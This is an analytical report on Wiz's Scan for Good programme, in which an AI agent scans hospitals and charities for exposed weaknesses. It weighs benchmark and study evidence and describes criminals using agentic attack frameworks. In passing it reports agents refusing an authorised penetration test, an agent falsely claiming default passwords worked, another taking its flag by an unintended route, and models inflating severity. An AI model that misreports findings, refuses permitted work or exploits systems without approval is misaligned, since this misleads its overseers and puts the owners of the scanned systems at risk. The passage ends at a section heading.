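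Healthcare is on Google's list of priorities, so a large hospital group could apply to Fairwind directly. But a rural hospital with no security staff would have nobody allowed to use the model. Scan for Good removes the need for such a person, because Wiz runs the tools and the hospital receives only the findings.

How much the restriction achieves depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Wiz reported thousands of serious findings a week when the Red Agent was using Claude Opus, which Anthropic sells commercially. The agent also had Wiz's software and knowledge of its customers' systems, but the result suggests that a capable attacker could do some of this work without a Fairwind membership. The window Flynn describes may exist for the newest abilities, but for the ordinary mistakes in most of the published cases, it had probably begun to close before the programme started.

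## How reliable is AI at finding flaws in live systems?

Luttwak and Nagli write that organisations have fixed "hundreds" of exposures because of Scan for Good, and that Wiz's Red Agent has found "thousands" of high and critical exposures. The second figure covers all of the agent's work, presumably mostly for paying customers, so it doesn't measure what the programme has done for hospitals and charities.

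The totals are good evidence that the AI finds real problems, but not that it finds them reliably. Wiz does not appear to have published how many organisations it scanned, how many of the AI's reports were false or how many weaknesses it missed. It also hasn't explained how it decides that an exposure is "high" or "critical". One company might rate an exposed list of staff phone numbers as high and another as medium, so their totals would differ even if they found the same exposures.

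### What a count of fixes leaves out

Imagine two scanning programmes that can both truthfully announce 300 fixes. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations scanned | 400 | 5,000 |
| Serious weaknesses those organisations have | 500 | 4,000 |
| Weaknesses the AI reports | 450 | 2,000 |
| Reports that are real | 400 | 400 |
| Weaknesses fixed | 300 | 300 |
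| Hit rate (share of reports that are real) | 89% | 20% |
| Miss rate (share of weaknesses the AI fails to report) | 20% | 90% |

A clean result from Programme A gives a hospital some reassurance, but one from Programme B gives it almost none, and B's researchers also have to work through 1,600 false reports. Both programmes lead to 300 fixes, so the number of fixes doesn't show the difference between them.

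Wiz could probably easily publish the share of its AI's findings that are real, since its researchers already check them. The share of flaws the AI misses is hard to measure, because no real organisation has a complete list of its own weaknesses. Researchers get around this by testing AI on known flaws, or by having several testers examine the same system and comparing what they find.

### CyberGym and the skill of reading code

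The scores that Google and Wiz advertise come from CyberGym, a benchmark that compares AI systems on known software flaws. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 vulnerabilities that developers had already repaired in 188 open-source projects. For each one, the AI gets the source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, which usually includes its type and rough location. The AI then has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it succeeds if that input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

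Scores have risen quickly. The best model scored 22% when Wang and colleagues published their results. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Wiz's *Atlas* reports 90.9% for Project Atlas, the company's AI system for finding flaws in source code. That score put Project Atlas first in the public ranking at the time.

The gap between the two scores may not mean much. Atlas is a team of agents that gives each task to whichever model does it best, while the Google score is for one model. CyberGym's ranking also counts a flaw as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a system that makes more attempts has an advantage.

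CyberGym's main task tests whether AI can reproduce a known vulnerability, which Wiz calls "a different, arguably easier problem than discovering an unknown one". *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers the whole process from discovery to repair, using 920 flaws in 139 projects. These projects are also open source, so it still doesn't test AI on running websites.

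A score of 90% also might not mean similar results on a hospital's website for other reasons. The flaws in CyberGym's tests are memory errors, which are mistakes in how a program handles the computer's memory, mostly in software written in C and C++. Such an error can crash the program, which is a clear sign of a flaw. A booking site that shows one patient another patient's appointment gives no such sign. An outside tester also usually has no source code to read.

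Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark* also suggests that skill in one area doesn't guarantee skill in another. It compares AI agents on 257 challenges in five categories, and no pairing of agent and model came first in all five. The same model's score could change by more than 40 percentage points depending on the agent software around it. Wiz tested older models, so the scores are out of date, but judging an agent by its model alone is probably still a mistake.

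One published figure, from Wiz's internal benchmark for penetration testing, is closer to the programme's work. Plumb reports that 3.8 Flash Cyber's recall, the share of real vulnerabilities it finds, was 7.5% to 9.7% higher than that of leading models, at between a fifth and a half of the cost. Wiz gave only the improvement, not the recall scores themselves. If the percentages are relative, a gain of nearly 10% could mean going from 20% to 22% or from 80% to 88%, a difference that would matter to a hospital.

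### Atlas and the PHP flaws

Wiz says Atlas has also found more than 200 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. When Atlas suspects a flaw, one agent argues that it is real, another argues that it isn't, and a third decides. The system then tries to trigger the flaw in a test environment. Wiz says this keeps false reports low, but it gives no rate.

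The PHP flaws that Wiz announced in October 2026 are the best-known result of this kind of work. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reports that the researchers used Atlas, Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaws were memory errors in PHP itself, not mistakes in website configuration.

UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, a summary of a TIME article, reports that in early August the Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in WordPress, a program for running websites, could also be used against a similar program called Drupal. Eight hours later the agent answered no, but reported a problem it had come across in PHP. Tzadik at first assumed the model had made a mistake. The team needed several more days to understand and reproduce the flaw.

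The Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) cites the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, as saying that the vulnerabilities had been known since at least 2024. Work on a fix had stalled because there seemed to be no practical way to exploit them, but AI helped show that there was one.

That code analysis is remarkable, and arguably harder than anything in the published Scan for Good cases. But it is little help in estimating how many open databases or missing access checks the Red Agent would overlook at a town council.

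### Wiz's experiment with Irregular

Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes an experiment with Irregular, a security lab that studies advanced AI models. The two companies built ten practice websites, each with a weakness based on a real case. Each site contained a "flag", a unique piece of text that an AI was supposed to be able to reach only by exploiting the weakness. An experienced penetration tester first solved all ten to make sure they were fair. The companies then tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, models from the second half of 2025.

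All three models solved the same nine challenges. Counting failed attempts, six of these cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10. For comparison, most of the real cases behind the challenges had earned the people who reported them between $2,000 and $27,500.

On the three more expensive challenges, the models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. Wiz counts these challenges as solved because an attacker can try again. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, five runs have an 83% chance of finding the flaw at least once. This is a sensible way to measure the danger from attackers, but it overstates the reliability of a single defensive scan. At a 30% success rate, a defender who ran the AI once would miss the flaw 70% of the time.

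The models never solved the challenge that required searching the history of public code for leaked credentials. They kept attacking the website directly, while the human tester switched to a different approach. Scan for Good has since found credentials in public places, including the code of a cloud provider's website, so Wiz may have partly fixed this weakness. On another site, the flaw was just a folder left open to the internet. The models guessed folder names from lists they wrote themselves, and in some runs they left out an obvious name and spent their time on much more sophisticated attacks.

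The companies also tested the AI with less direction, pointing it at the domain that hosted all the practice sites and asking it to find whatever it could. This may be the most relevant test for a hospital, where no one has identified the vulnerable site in advance. The AI found fewer flags, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The models tended to jump from site to site without following up promising leads. Wiz doesn't say how many of the nine they missed.

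Even then, the AI had flags to aim for. Without them, the researchers saw more false reports, and the models exaggerated the severity of minor findings. This is one reason to want an explanation of the "high and critical" label on the Red Agent's thousands of exposures. The flags weren't perfect either, since one agent got its flag from the test set-up's database, which the researchers had left accessible by mistake.

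Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that the companies also tried an agent on a real break-in at one of Wiz's customers. The agent spent an hour and about 500 actions looking for the way in and found nothing. A human investigator then took about five minutes to find it, a management page open to the internet that still had its default password.

The comparison was a bit unfair to the AI. The researchers gave it a few folders from an earlier search to start with, and it stuck to those. The human, after watching it fail, searched with a much longer list of possible addresses. Still, an exposed page with a default password is the kind of flaw Scan for Good is supposed to catch.

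Despite its title, Wiz's article gives no score for humans, because the tester's job was to check that the challenges could be solved. Wiz also picked the challenges itself, and ten are too few to give a dependable success rate.

### AI agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how AI compares with people. The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, had ten professionals and several AI agents test a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines for flaws. They paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor directs a group of smaller agents and a separate component checks their findings,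 and scored its first ten hours of work.

| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, combined | 71 | 69 (97%) | About $60 each, at typical US pay |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 (82%) | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 (55%) | $18 |

ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Severe and technically difficult findings earned more points, but ARTEMIS would still have come third on a simple count of valid reports. The other agents did worse than most of the professionals. Three of them found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck early.

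Lin and colleagues highlight that AI cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version got nearly half its reports wrong, and the version that came second cost about as much as a professional. Neither AI version's figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

Every tester, human or AI, missed most of the vulnerabilities. The professionals together found 49 different ones, and there may have been others that nobody found. The most any one professional found was 13, about a quarter of the 49, and the better version of ARTEMIS found nine, less than a fifth. However, the testers had only ten hours, while a normal penetration test lasts one to two weeks.

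People and AI missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page designed for use with a mouse. ARTEMIS struggled with the page, reported some minor problems with it and moved on. It also reported that default passwords had worked on one system when the site had only sent it back to the login page. But it got into an old server that none of the professionals could, because their browsers refused to load the page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was apparently identifying what to look for rather than carrying out the test.

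The study covered one university, and the sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The testers had student accounts and could reach internal parts of the network, whereas Scan for Good looks at public websites and services from outside. The researchers were also testing their own agent, though they published a fairly frank list of its mistakes.

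Today's agents are probably better than ARTEMIS. RAND, a US research institute, had found that people struggled with a set of hacking exercises even with eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI agent, solved each of the same exercises in under an hour using models available in April 2026, for less than $20 in total. The exercises had clear goals and nobody was defending the systems, so the results don't show how often agents miss flaws in live networks. But they make it unwise to assume that the Red Agent of late 2026 misses as much as ARTEMIS did.

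### False reports in newer tests

False reports have remained a problem with newer models. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents on about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a demonstration the agents had run on their own copy of the application. A second round of AI checks cut the list in half. The researchers checked the rest by hand and still found many false reports, though they don't give a number.

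Some of the supposed flaws existed only in the test copy, or could be used only by someone who already had the access the flaw would give them. In another case, an agent warned that one user could see another's data, but the application was meant to let the two share it.

The Red Agent tests the real service, so differences between a copy and the original should affect it less. But it could easily misunderstand what a hospital intended. If it finds a page of staff phone numbers, the page may be a leak or the staff directory. A Wiz researcher can often tell which, but sometimes only the hospital will know.

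According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), about 15% of the security reports sent to the developers of cURL, a tool that transfers data over networks, had historically been valid. In 2025, amid a flood of poor AI-written reports, the share fell to 5%, and in early 2026 the developers stopped paying for reports. AI-written reports have since improved. The episode mostly reflects careless use of AI, and Wiz's researchers aren't careless. But at 5%, the developers had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, and a rural hospital with a single IT person couldn't do that for long. Having people check the findings before sending them may help such a hospital more than a somewhat better model would.

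Having a person check the AI's reports doesn't reveal the weaknesses it missed. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, tested nine combinations of agent and model on three practice applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a security company, but they tested agents made by others. No combination found every vulnerability in a single run, and some that made fewer false reports also missed more vulnerabilities.

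Running the agents again helped some more than others. Over three runs, one combination of model and agent nearly doubled the share of vulnerabilities it found and stayed fairly precise. Another, using the same model in a different agent, accumulated so many false reports that its overall score by one measure fell below its average for a single run. If the Red Agent behaves like the first, a hospital could gain a lot from a second and third scan even if its website hadn't changed. If it behaves more like the second, Wiz's researchers would spend much of the extra time discarding false reports.

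## Has AI made weakly defended public services easier to attack?

Luttwak and Nagli argue that action is needed now because AI is making it "dramatically easier" to find exposed systems and connect their weaknesses, and many essential organisations lack the means to keep up. Their argument contains three claims. Strong evidence now supports the first, that attackers use AI more than before. Attacks through public-facing applications have probably risen too, though AI may not be the main cause. It is also plausible that hospitals, municipalities and utilities are especially short of money and staff, but Wiz offers no figures for this.

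### Attackers' use of AI

When Wiz launched the programme, the first claim was still partly a forecast. Two days earlier, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued security updates at record rates over the summer, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably.

On 24 November, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents carry out much of a break-in. Their makers originally meant them for authorised testing, which is also the intended use of Wiz's Red Agent. The attackers ran them on cheap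 open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

American agencies have seen the same thing. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI also said that attackers had used ARTEX, the best known of the frameworks, since at least August, and listed healthcare, energy and government among the targets.

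Johnson describes one attack that is close to what Wiz fears. The attacker gave an AI model the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked it to find a way in, with almost no further instructions. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an injection flaw, the same general kind of flaw that Wiz found at the AI training-data platform. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who described the attack, says the company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI.

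It is much harder to say how big the rise is. CISA called it "marked" but did not say how many incidents it had handled, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, but some of them may belong to legitimate testers. Part of the rise could also come from better recognition, since the frameworks leave obvious traces and the agencies have told people what to look for, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

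Britain's annual totals don't help much either. The NCSC gave support in 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It handled 429 the year before, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). The lower total is weak evidence of a fall, because the later year ended just as the rise began and the agency may have changed how it counts. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) quotes a rate of nationally significant incidents equivalent to about 200 a year, while the annual review lists only 80.

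### Attacks through public-facing applications

IBM's 2026 threat index found that exploitation of public-facing applications rose 44% in a year and was the most common way into an organisation. This supports Wiz's decision to focus on websites, APIs and applications.

The 44% rise is weaker evidence about AI. The figure covers 2025, so it predates the attacks that alarmed the NCSC and the FBI. IBM attributes the rise to a growing number of software vulnerabilities, badly configured applications and organisations' adoption of AI, which gives attackers more targets. IBM also says AI is helping attackers work faster, but doesn't name that as a cause of the rise.

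Google's analysts found that disclosures of flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Attackers used 22 zero-days in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Google sells defences against such attacks, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Zero-days also differ from the forgotten keys and missing checks in most of Wiz's published cases.

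A scan of public websites covers only some of the ways attackers get in. According to the NCSC's annual review, as reported by ITPro, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through a public-facing application, phishing (messages that trick people into giving something away), misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. The Red Agent can find a vulnerable application and perhaps a leaked password, but it can't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake login page.

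The FBI and the NCSC, neither of which has a scanning product to sell, back Wiz quite directly on how attackers connect weaknesses. The FBI says the new attacks chain several small misconfigurations together until they reach administrator control (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The NCSC says an attacker can now find within minutes a forgotten key or unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The national archive's key and the hospital's alert channel both fit that description.

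### Why small targets have become more attractive

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, explains well why this matters for a town council, in an argument summarised in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans that were the same everywhere. An AI agent is cheap enough to examine an obscure organisation's home-made applications and forgotten web addresses as closely as a skilled person would.

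AI agents could make small clinics profitable to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skilled criminal needs two days to break into a small clinic, that this time is worth $1,000, and that one clinic in 50 pays a $20,000 ransom. The criminal collects an average of $400 per attempt and so loses $600, which makes a bank a better target. If an agent can do the same work for $20, the criminal makes an average of $380 per attempt, and every small clinic becomes worth attacking.

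Breaking in is only part of an extortion gang's work. Gangs also have to negotiate with their victims, which puts some limit on how many small ones are worth attacking. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that one gang told an American company trying to meet its demands to wait until the gang had capacity.

Attackers also threaten utilities' industrial equipment, which the programme may not cover. In August, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens industrial controllers at water, food, energy and other facilities. The agencies said AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time such attacks require (Starks, 2026, *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*). Siemens replied that the warning described no new flaws in its controllers, and that it had not seen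 more attacks.

### The shortage of money and staff

Luttwak, Nagli and Popa all say that some organisations lack the resources to keep up, but none gives figures for security staff or budgets at hospitals, municipalities or utilities.

According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC made a similar prediction in May 2025. It expected a growing divide by 2027 between organisations that can keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that can't, but didn't say which kinds would fall behind.

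More recently, the agency has blamed underinvestment by organisations of all sizes. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that Richard Horne, who runs the agency, criticised leaders who had "got away with tech on the cheap". That includes both companies that could have spent more and charities that had nothing to spend, and Wiz's offer makes most sense for the charities.

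Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors. Many countries regulate hospitals and utilities fairly closely, so by his account they may not be the worst defended, though many small charities would fit his description. Old technology may be as big a problem as staffing in some places. According to the NCSC's review, critical sectors, including energy, still depend on old systems that were not designed to be connected to the internet. Replacing these systems is expensive, and a free scan would only show their owners that they can be reached online.

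Money also doesn't guarantee safety. TechRadar reports recent AI-assisted breaches at the CIA and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, both of which can spend vastly more than a rural hospital. Showing that small public bodies are in particular danger would require comparing how often attackers get into organisations of different sizes. The FBI and CISA warnings don't allow that comparison, because the FBI named no victims and CISA gave no count.

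The case for a shortage is still reasonable, mostly because of what the agencies ask organisations to do. CISA wants them to collect their logs on a separate protected system, rehearse their response to an attack and decide in advance who is authorised to contain one. A hospital with one IT person could agree with this advice and still not get round to it for years.

### What ordinary precautions can do

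The NCSC's officials heavily qualified their warning, writing that none of the weaknesses under attack were "new or novel" and that good practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. CISA agrees that the frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

This is good news for a programme that fixes simple exposures, because a simple repair is enough when the attack is unsophisticated. Limiting what the archive's key could do works equally well whether the attacker is a slow human or a fast AI agent.

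The NCSC's advice also suggests that AI isn't the only defence against AI. Its eight recommendations, listed by Infosecurity Magazine, include finding out what is exposed, closing services the public doesn't need, fixing flaws and limiting how many requests one account can make. An organisation can follow all eight without AI. The August alert about industrial controllers also recommended traditional defences, as former CISA official Michael Garcia pointed out.

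Some in the security industry come close to saying that defenders need AI, though Luttwak and Nagli don't go that far. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, told MeriTalk that attackers are automating and "cyber defenders must too". He cited his company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. That speed is a strong argument for some automation. The FBI likewise wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, with staff reviewing the response afterwards. But in many cases a fixed rule can do that without AI, and a hospital that has removed a leaked key from its website doesn't need to race attackers to revoke it.

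If good practice stops nearly all these attacks, it is harder to explain why such simple weaknesses are still there. Security people have been telling organisations to change default passwords for decades. The NCSC's list begins with knowing what you have exposed, which is what an overstretched organisation is least likely to know. An outside scan can supply that knowledge cheaply. This seems a better argument for Scan for Good than the idea that defenders need AI because attackers have it.

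The reassurance may not last, either. Google's analysts found a system that automatically turned newly released security updates into working attacks, which leaves less time to install the updates. In December, another NCSC post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, argued that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

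Wiz co-founder Yinon Costica thinks defenders can beat attackers because they know their own systems. In a speech that Computer Weekly covered in April 2026, Costica argued that the same AI model gives very different results depending on the context it receives. Attackers "hopefully have much less context about us", so an organisation that uses AI to probe its own systems first should find its weaknesses before attackers do.

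This is convincing for a large company that has connected its cloud accounts to Wiz, but much less so for an outside scan of a small hospital, where the Red Agent may have little more information than an attacker does. The hospital may not have much context to share either. A contractor who left years ago may have built its booking site, and nobody on the current staff may know which server it runs on.

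Wiz still has some advantages over attackers. It can ask the hospital what a page is for, while an attacker has to guess, and it doesn't need to hide because it has permission. It can also use what it learns from one hospital's mistake when it scans the next, though a criminal gang can do that too. The most valuable advantage is probably reaching a hospital before attackers do, which Costica also stresses, but attackers were already using ARTEX against healthcare organisations a month or more before Scan for Good launched.

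Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture and one of the three officials behind the November post, believes that AI favours attackers for now. Martin's September article sets out his reasoning. An attack gives a clear signal when it works, which suits an automated tool, and attackers lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders often get no such signal, and a defensive change to a live system can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

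Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, disputes this, saying that attackers have constraints too. They may go to prison if their agent enters the wrong network or leaves evidence, while an engineer who breaks a hospital's remote access faces much milder consequences at work. Krell thinks defenders could catch up by approving certain low-risk, reversible changes in advance. That is sensible advice, but someone has to list those changes and test that they can be undone.

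Chismon's argument is fairly favourable to the scanning half of Wiz's programme, because looking for weaknesses is an attacker's task that defenders can also do, and it has a clear signal of success. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency regards penetration testing as a use of automation that generally keeps the risk to the business low, partly because testers can examine an application before it goes live. Wiz tests services that are already live, so that reassurance only partly applies. Chismon's objection applies most strongly to repairs. Correcting a permission on a hospital's booking system could stop patients from booking, and even with AI, someone at the hospital still has to decide when to risk it.

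## What keeps the scanning lawful and safe?

Under Scan for Good's four main rules, Wiz tests only where it has permission, stops once it has enough proof, has a person check each finding, and tells the owner privately. Luttwak and Nagli published the rules in the launch post, and Antipov summarised them. The table compares statements from the post with Antipov's summary.

| Rule | Luttwak and Nagli | Antipov's summary |
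|---|---|---|
| Permission | Wiz tests "where authorized" | The owner must explicitly consent, or have a bug bounty or disclosure policy |
| Minimal proof | Researchers validated findings "only far enough to confirm real-world impact" | The agents must stop once they have minimal proof of the risk |
| Human review | Wiz Research validated every published example | A person checks each finding and assesses its consequences |
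| Disclosure | Wiz told each affected organisation privately | The reviewer decides how to report the problem |

A hospital that consents to scanning can agree with Wiz on what to test and when, and can warn its staff. If it only has a disclosure policy, which invites testers in general, it may not know that Wiz has tested its systems until a report arrives. Such policies usually set limits, such as ruling out tests that could overload a service, and Wiz would have to keep to them.

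Human review may also protect less than it seems to. Wiz says the Red Agent exploited the Snowflake flaw by itself. If so, a person reviewed the result, but nobody approved the agent's use of the flaw beforehand. Review after the fact protects a hospital from false reports but comes too late to stop an agent from going too far.

Google has added an earlier check to CodeMender, its source-code tool, that lets people review its actions when it writes files or runs commands, according to Help Net Security. Asking a person to approve every request would make the Red Agent far too slow, but Wiz could require approval only for steps that might change something. Wiz does not appear to have said whether it does this.

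### Why permission matters in law

A penetration test and a break-in can consist of exactly the same steps, but the owner has agreed to the test. The clinic might hire a locksmith to try the side door, but it may well call the police if a stranger picks the lock at night, even if the stranger leaves a helpful note.

The main US law that applies to scanning is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and good intentions are not in themselves a defence. The Act also lets some victims sue for their losses.

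It can be hard to tell what counts as authorisation online. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared the question to whether a gate is up or down. A page that anyone can open without logging in arguably has no gate, so looking at the municipality's data service may not have broken a law like this one. American courts have not settled every such case, however. Using the national archive's administrator key without permission would be riskier, because it opens something the owner meant to keep closed, even though the owner left the key in public view.

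Owners can remove most of this doubt in advance. Wallarm, an API security company, states in its bug bounty policy that it considers research within the policy "authorized" under the Act. Lawyers call such a promise a safe harbour. HackerOne, which hosts Snowflake's programme, publishes standard safe harbours for its customers. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) describes one for people who test AI systems. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and to support them if somebody else does.

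HackerOne's promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. The same limit would apply to a hospital that signs up for Scan for Good, because it can't authorise scans of systems that belong to others and that it doesn't control. Wallarm tells researchers not to test some sites under its own web address because other companies run them. A hospital's booking page may likewise run on a contractor's server shared with other clinics. In that case Wiz might need the contractor's permission as well as the hospital's.

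Leaked keys raise the same problem. When the commercial Red Agent finds one, it tests the key with the outside company whose service it opens. Wiz calls these checks "safe, non-disruptive", but that doesn't mean the outside company has agreed to them. Many cloud providers let customers test their own accounts within limits, so the hospital's consent may often be enough. It would be sensible for the hospital to check its provider's terms before the scan.

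The US Justice Department gave testers some further protection in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make such systems safer. Wiz's rules on minimal proof and private disclosure fit that description well.

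Even with the policy, a company that sends AI agents into hospital websites has good reason to get written permission. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a hospital from suing, and the department can change it. Executive Order 14409, which CISA's acting director cited in support of AI-assisted testing, also directs the department to prioritise prosecuting AI-assisted intrusion.

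The law varies a lot within Europe. An IT contractor in Germany was investigating a client's problem with software from the company Modern Solution. He or she found a password in the software, used it to open a database, and discovered that it exposed many other people's data. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined the contractor €3,000 for unauthorised access to data, and a higher court upheld the conviction. Belgium has since 2023 protected people who test systems without permission if they mean no harm, go no further than necessary, and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre.

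The German case, like the archive's, involved a credential that the owner had left where others could find it. Wiz hasn't said which country the archive is in, or even whether it is in Europe, so outsiders can't tell how much legal protection Wiz would have had if it had acted without permission.

### What is known about permission for the early findings

Snowflake is the only early case with a public answer. Wiz says it was working under the company's disclosure programme on HackerOne, and Snowflake, in a statement quoted by ITPro, thanked Wiz for reporting the flaw through that programme.

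Wiz doesn't appear to have said what permission it had in any of the five public-interest cases. Luttwak and Nagli's promise to test "where authorized" is about future scans. They may have applied the same rule from the start. The hospitals could have asked for a scan, and the archive or the rail operator could have had a disclosure policy. Some of the five might already have been Wiz customers.

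The five organisations' cooperation on repairs suggests that they were content to work with Wiz once they knew about the problem, but it doesn't show that they had agreed to be scanned. Most organisations would accept help with a security flaw whether or not they had asked anyone to look for it. There is also no published evidence that Wiz lacked permission or that any of the five has complained.

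Wiz has a good reason not to name the organisations, but without the names, outsiders can't look up their policies. Wiz could largely solve this by adding a few words to each case, such as "with the owner's consent" or "under a disclosure policy". That would identify nobody and would help other hospitals judge what they were agreeing to.

Permission at the website-building platform is slightly more complicated. The platform owned the payments service, so it could presumably authorise a test, but the names and partial card numbers belonged to the shops' customers, and Wiz could hardly have asked all of them. The people whose data is at stake in security testing usually have no say, which makes the rule about minimal proof more important.

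### Disruption

A test can break the service it is supposed to protect. An old booking system might slow down or crash if an agent sends it too many requests at once. Even a single request can do harm if it changes something, for example by cancelling a real appointment to show that a stranger could do it.

Hospitals are less able to tolerate such mistakes than most organisations. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, notes that hospitals rely heavily on old systems and other companies' software, and that clinical systems have to stay available. These are good reasons to test carefully, but they are also why weaknesses go unfixed for so long, since a hospital can't easily shut down a clinical system to update it.

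Wiz's main safeguard is to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists. At the public hospital, for instance, a tester wouldn't need to send an alarm to the whole hospital to confirm that the alert channel would accept a stranger's command. Wiz doesn't describe how it confirmed this, but it reports no disruption there or in any of the other cases.

Minimal proof limits what Wiz does after it finds a vulnerability more than it limits the search, which may involve thousands of requests before the agent finds anything. Wiz does not appear to have published a limit on how fast the agents may send requests to a participating hospital, or said whether the hospital can stop a scan that causes problems. Having a researcher watch throughout, as in the ARTEMIS study, would be expensive for hundreds of organisations, but an agreed testing time and a staffed phone line would cost very little.

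### Exposure of personal data

A tester may have to read a patient's record to show that a stranger could. If the tester is an AI agent, the record may also end up in the agent's logs, and perhaps with the company that runs the language model. The test makes the hospital safer for the patient, but it can also expose the patient's diagnosis to another organisation.

Wiz's best example of limiting this harm is the municipality, where it confirmed the exposure without collecting residents' data in bulk. A tester can often confirm an exposure this way by looking at one or two records and the total the service reports. At Snowflake, Wiz said it deleted the data it had accessed.

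Luttwak and Nagli don't mention deletion in the public-interest cases, and it is unclear how long Wiz keeps records that an agent has accessed. The Red Agent has run on Anthropic's models as well as Google's, so a hospital might reasonably ask which model the agent is using and whether patient data could leave Google.

American hospitals may also need a business associate agreement, a contract generally required before an outside company handles patient information on their behalf. Edathumparampil says these agreements make healthcare purchasing take longer even when the hospital has the money. A hospital might still need one for a free scan, and it probably would not have signed one if Wiz tested it under a disclosure policy.

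### A store of unfixed flaws

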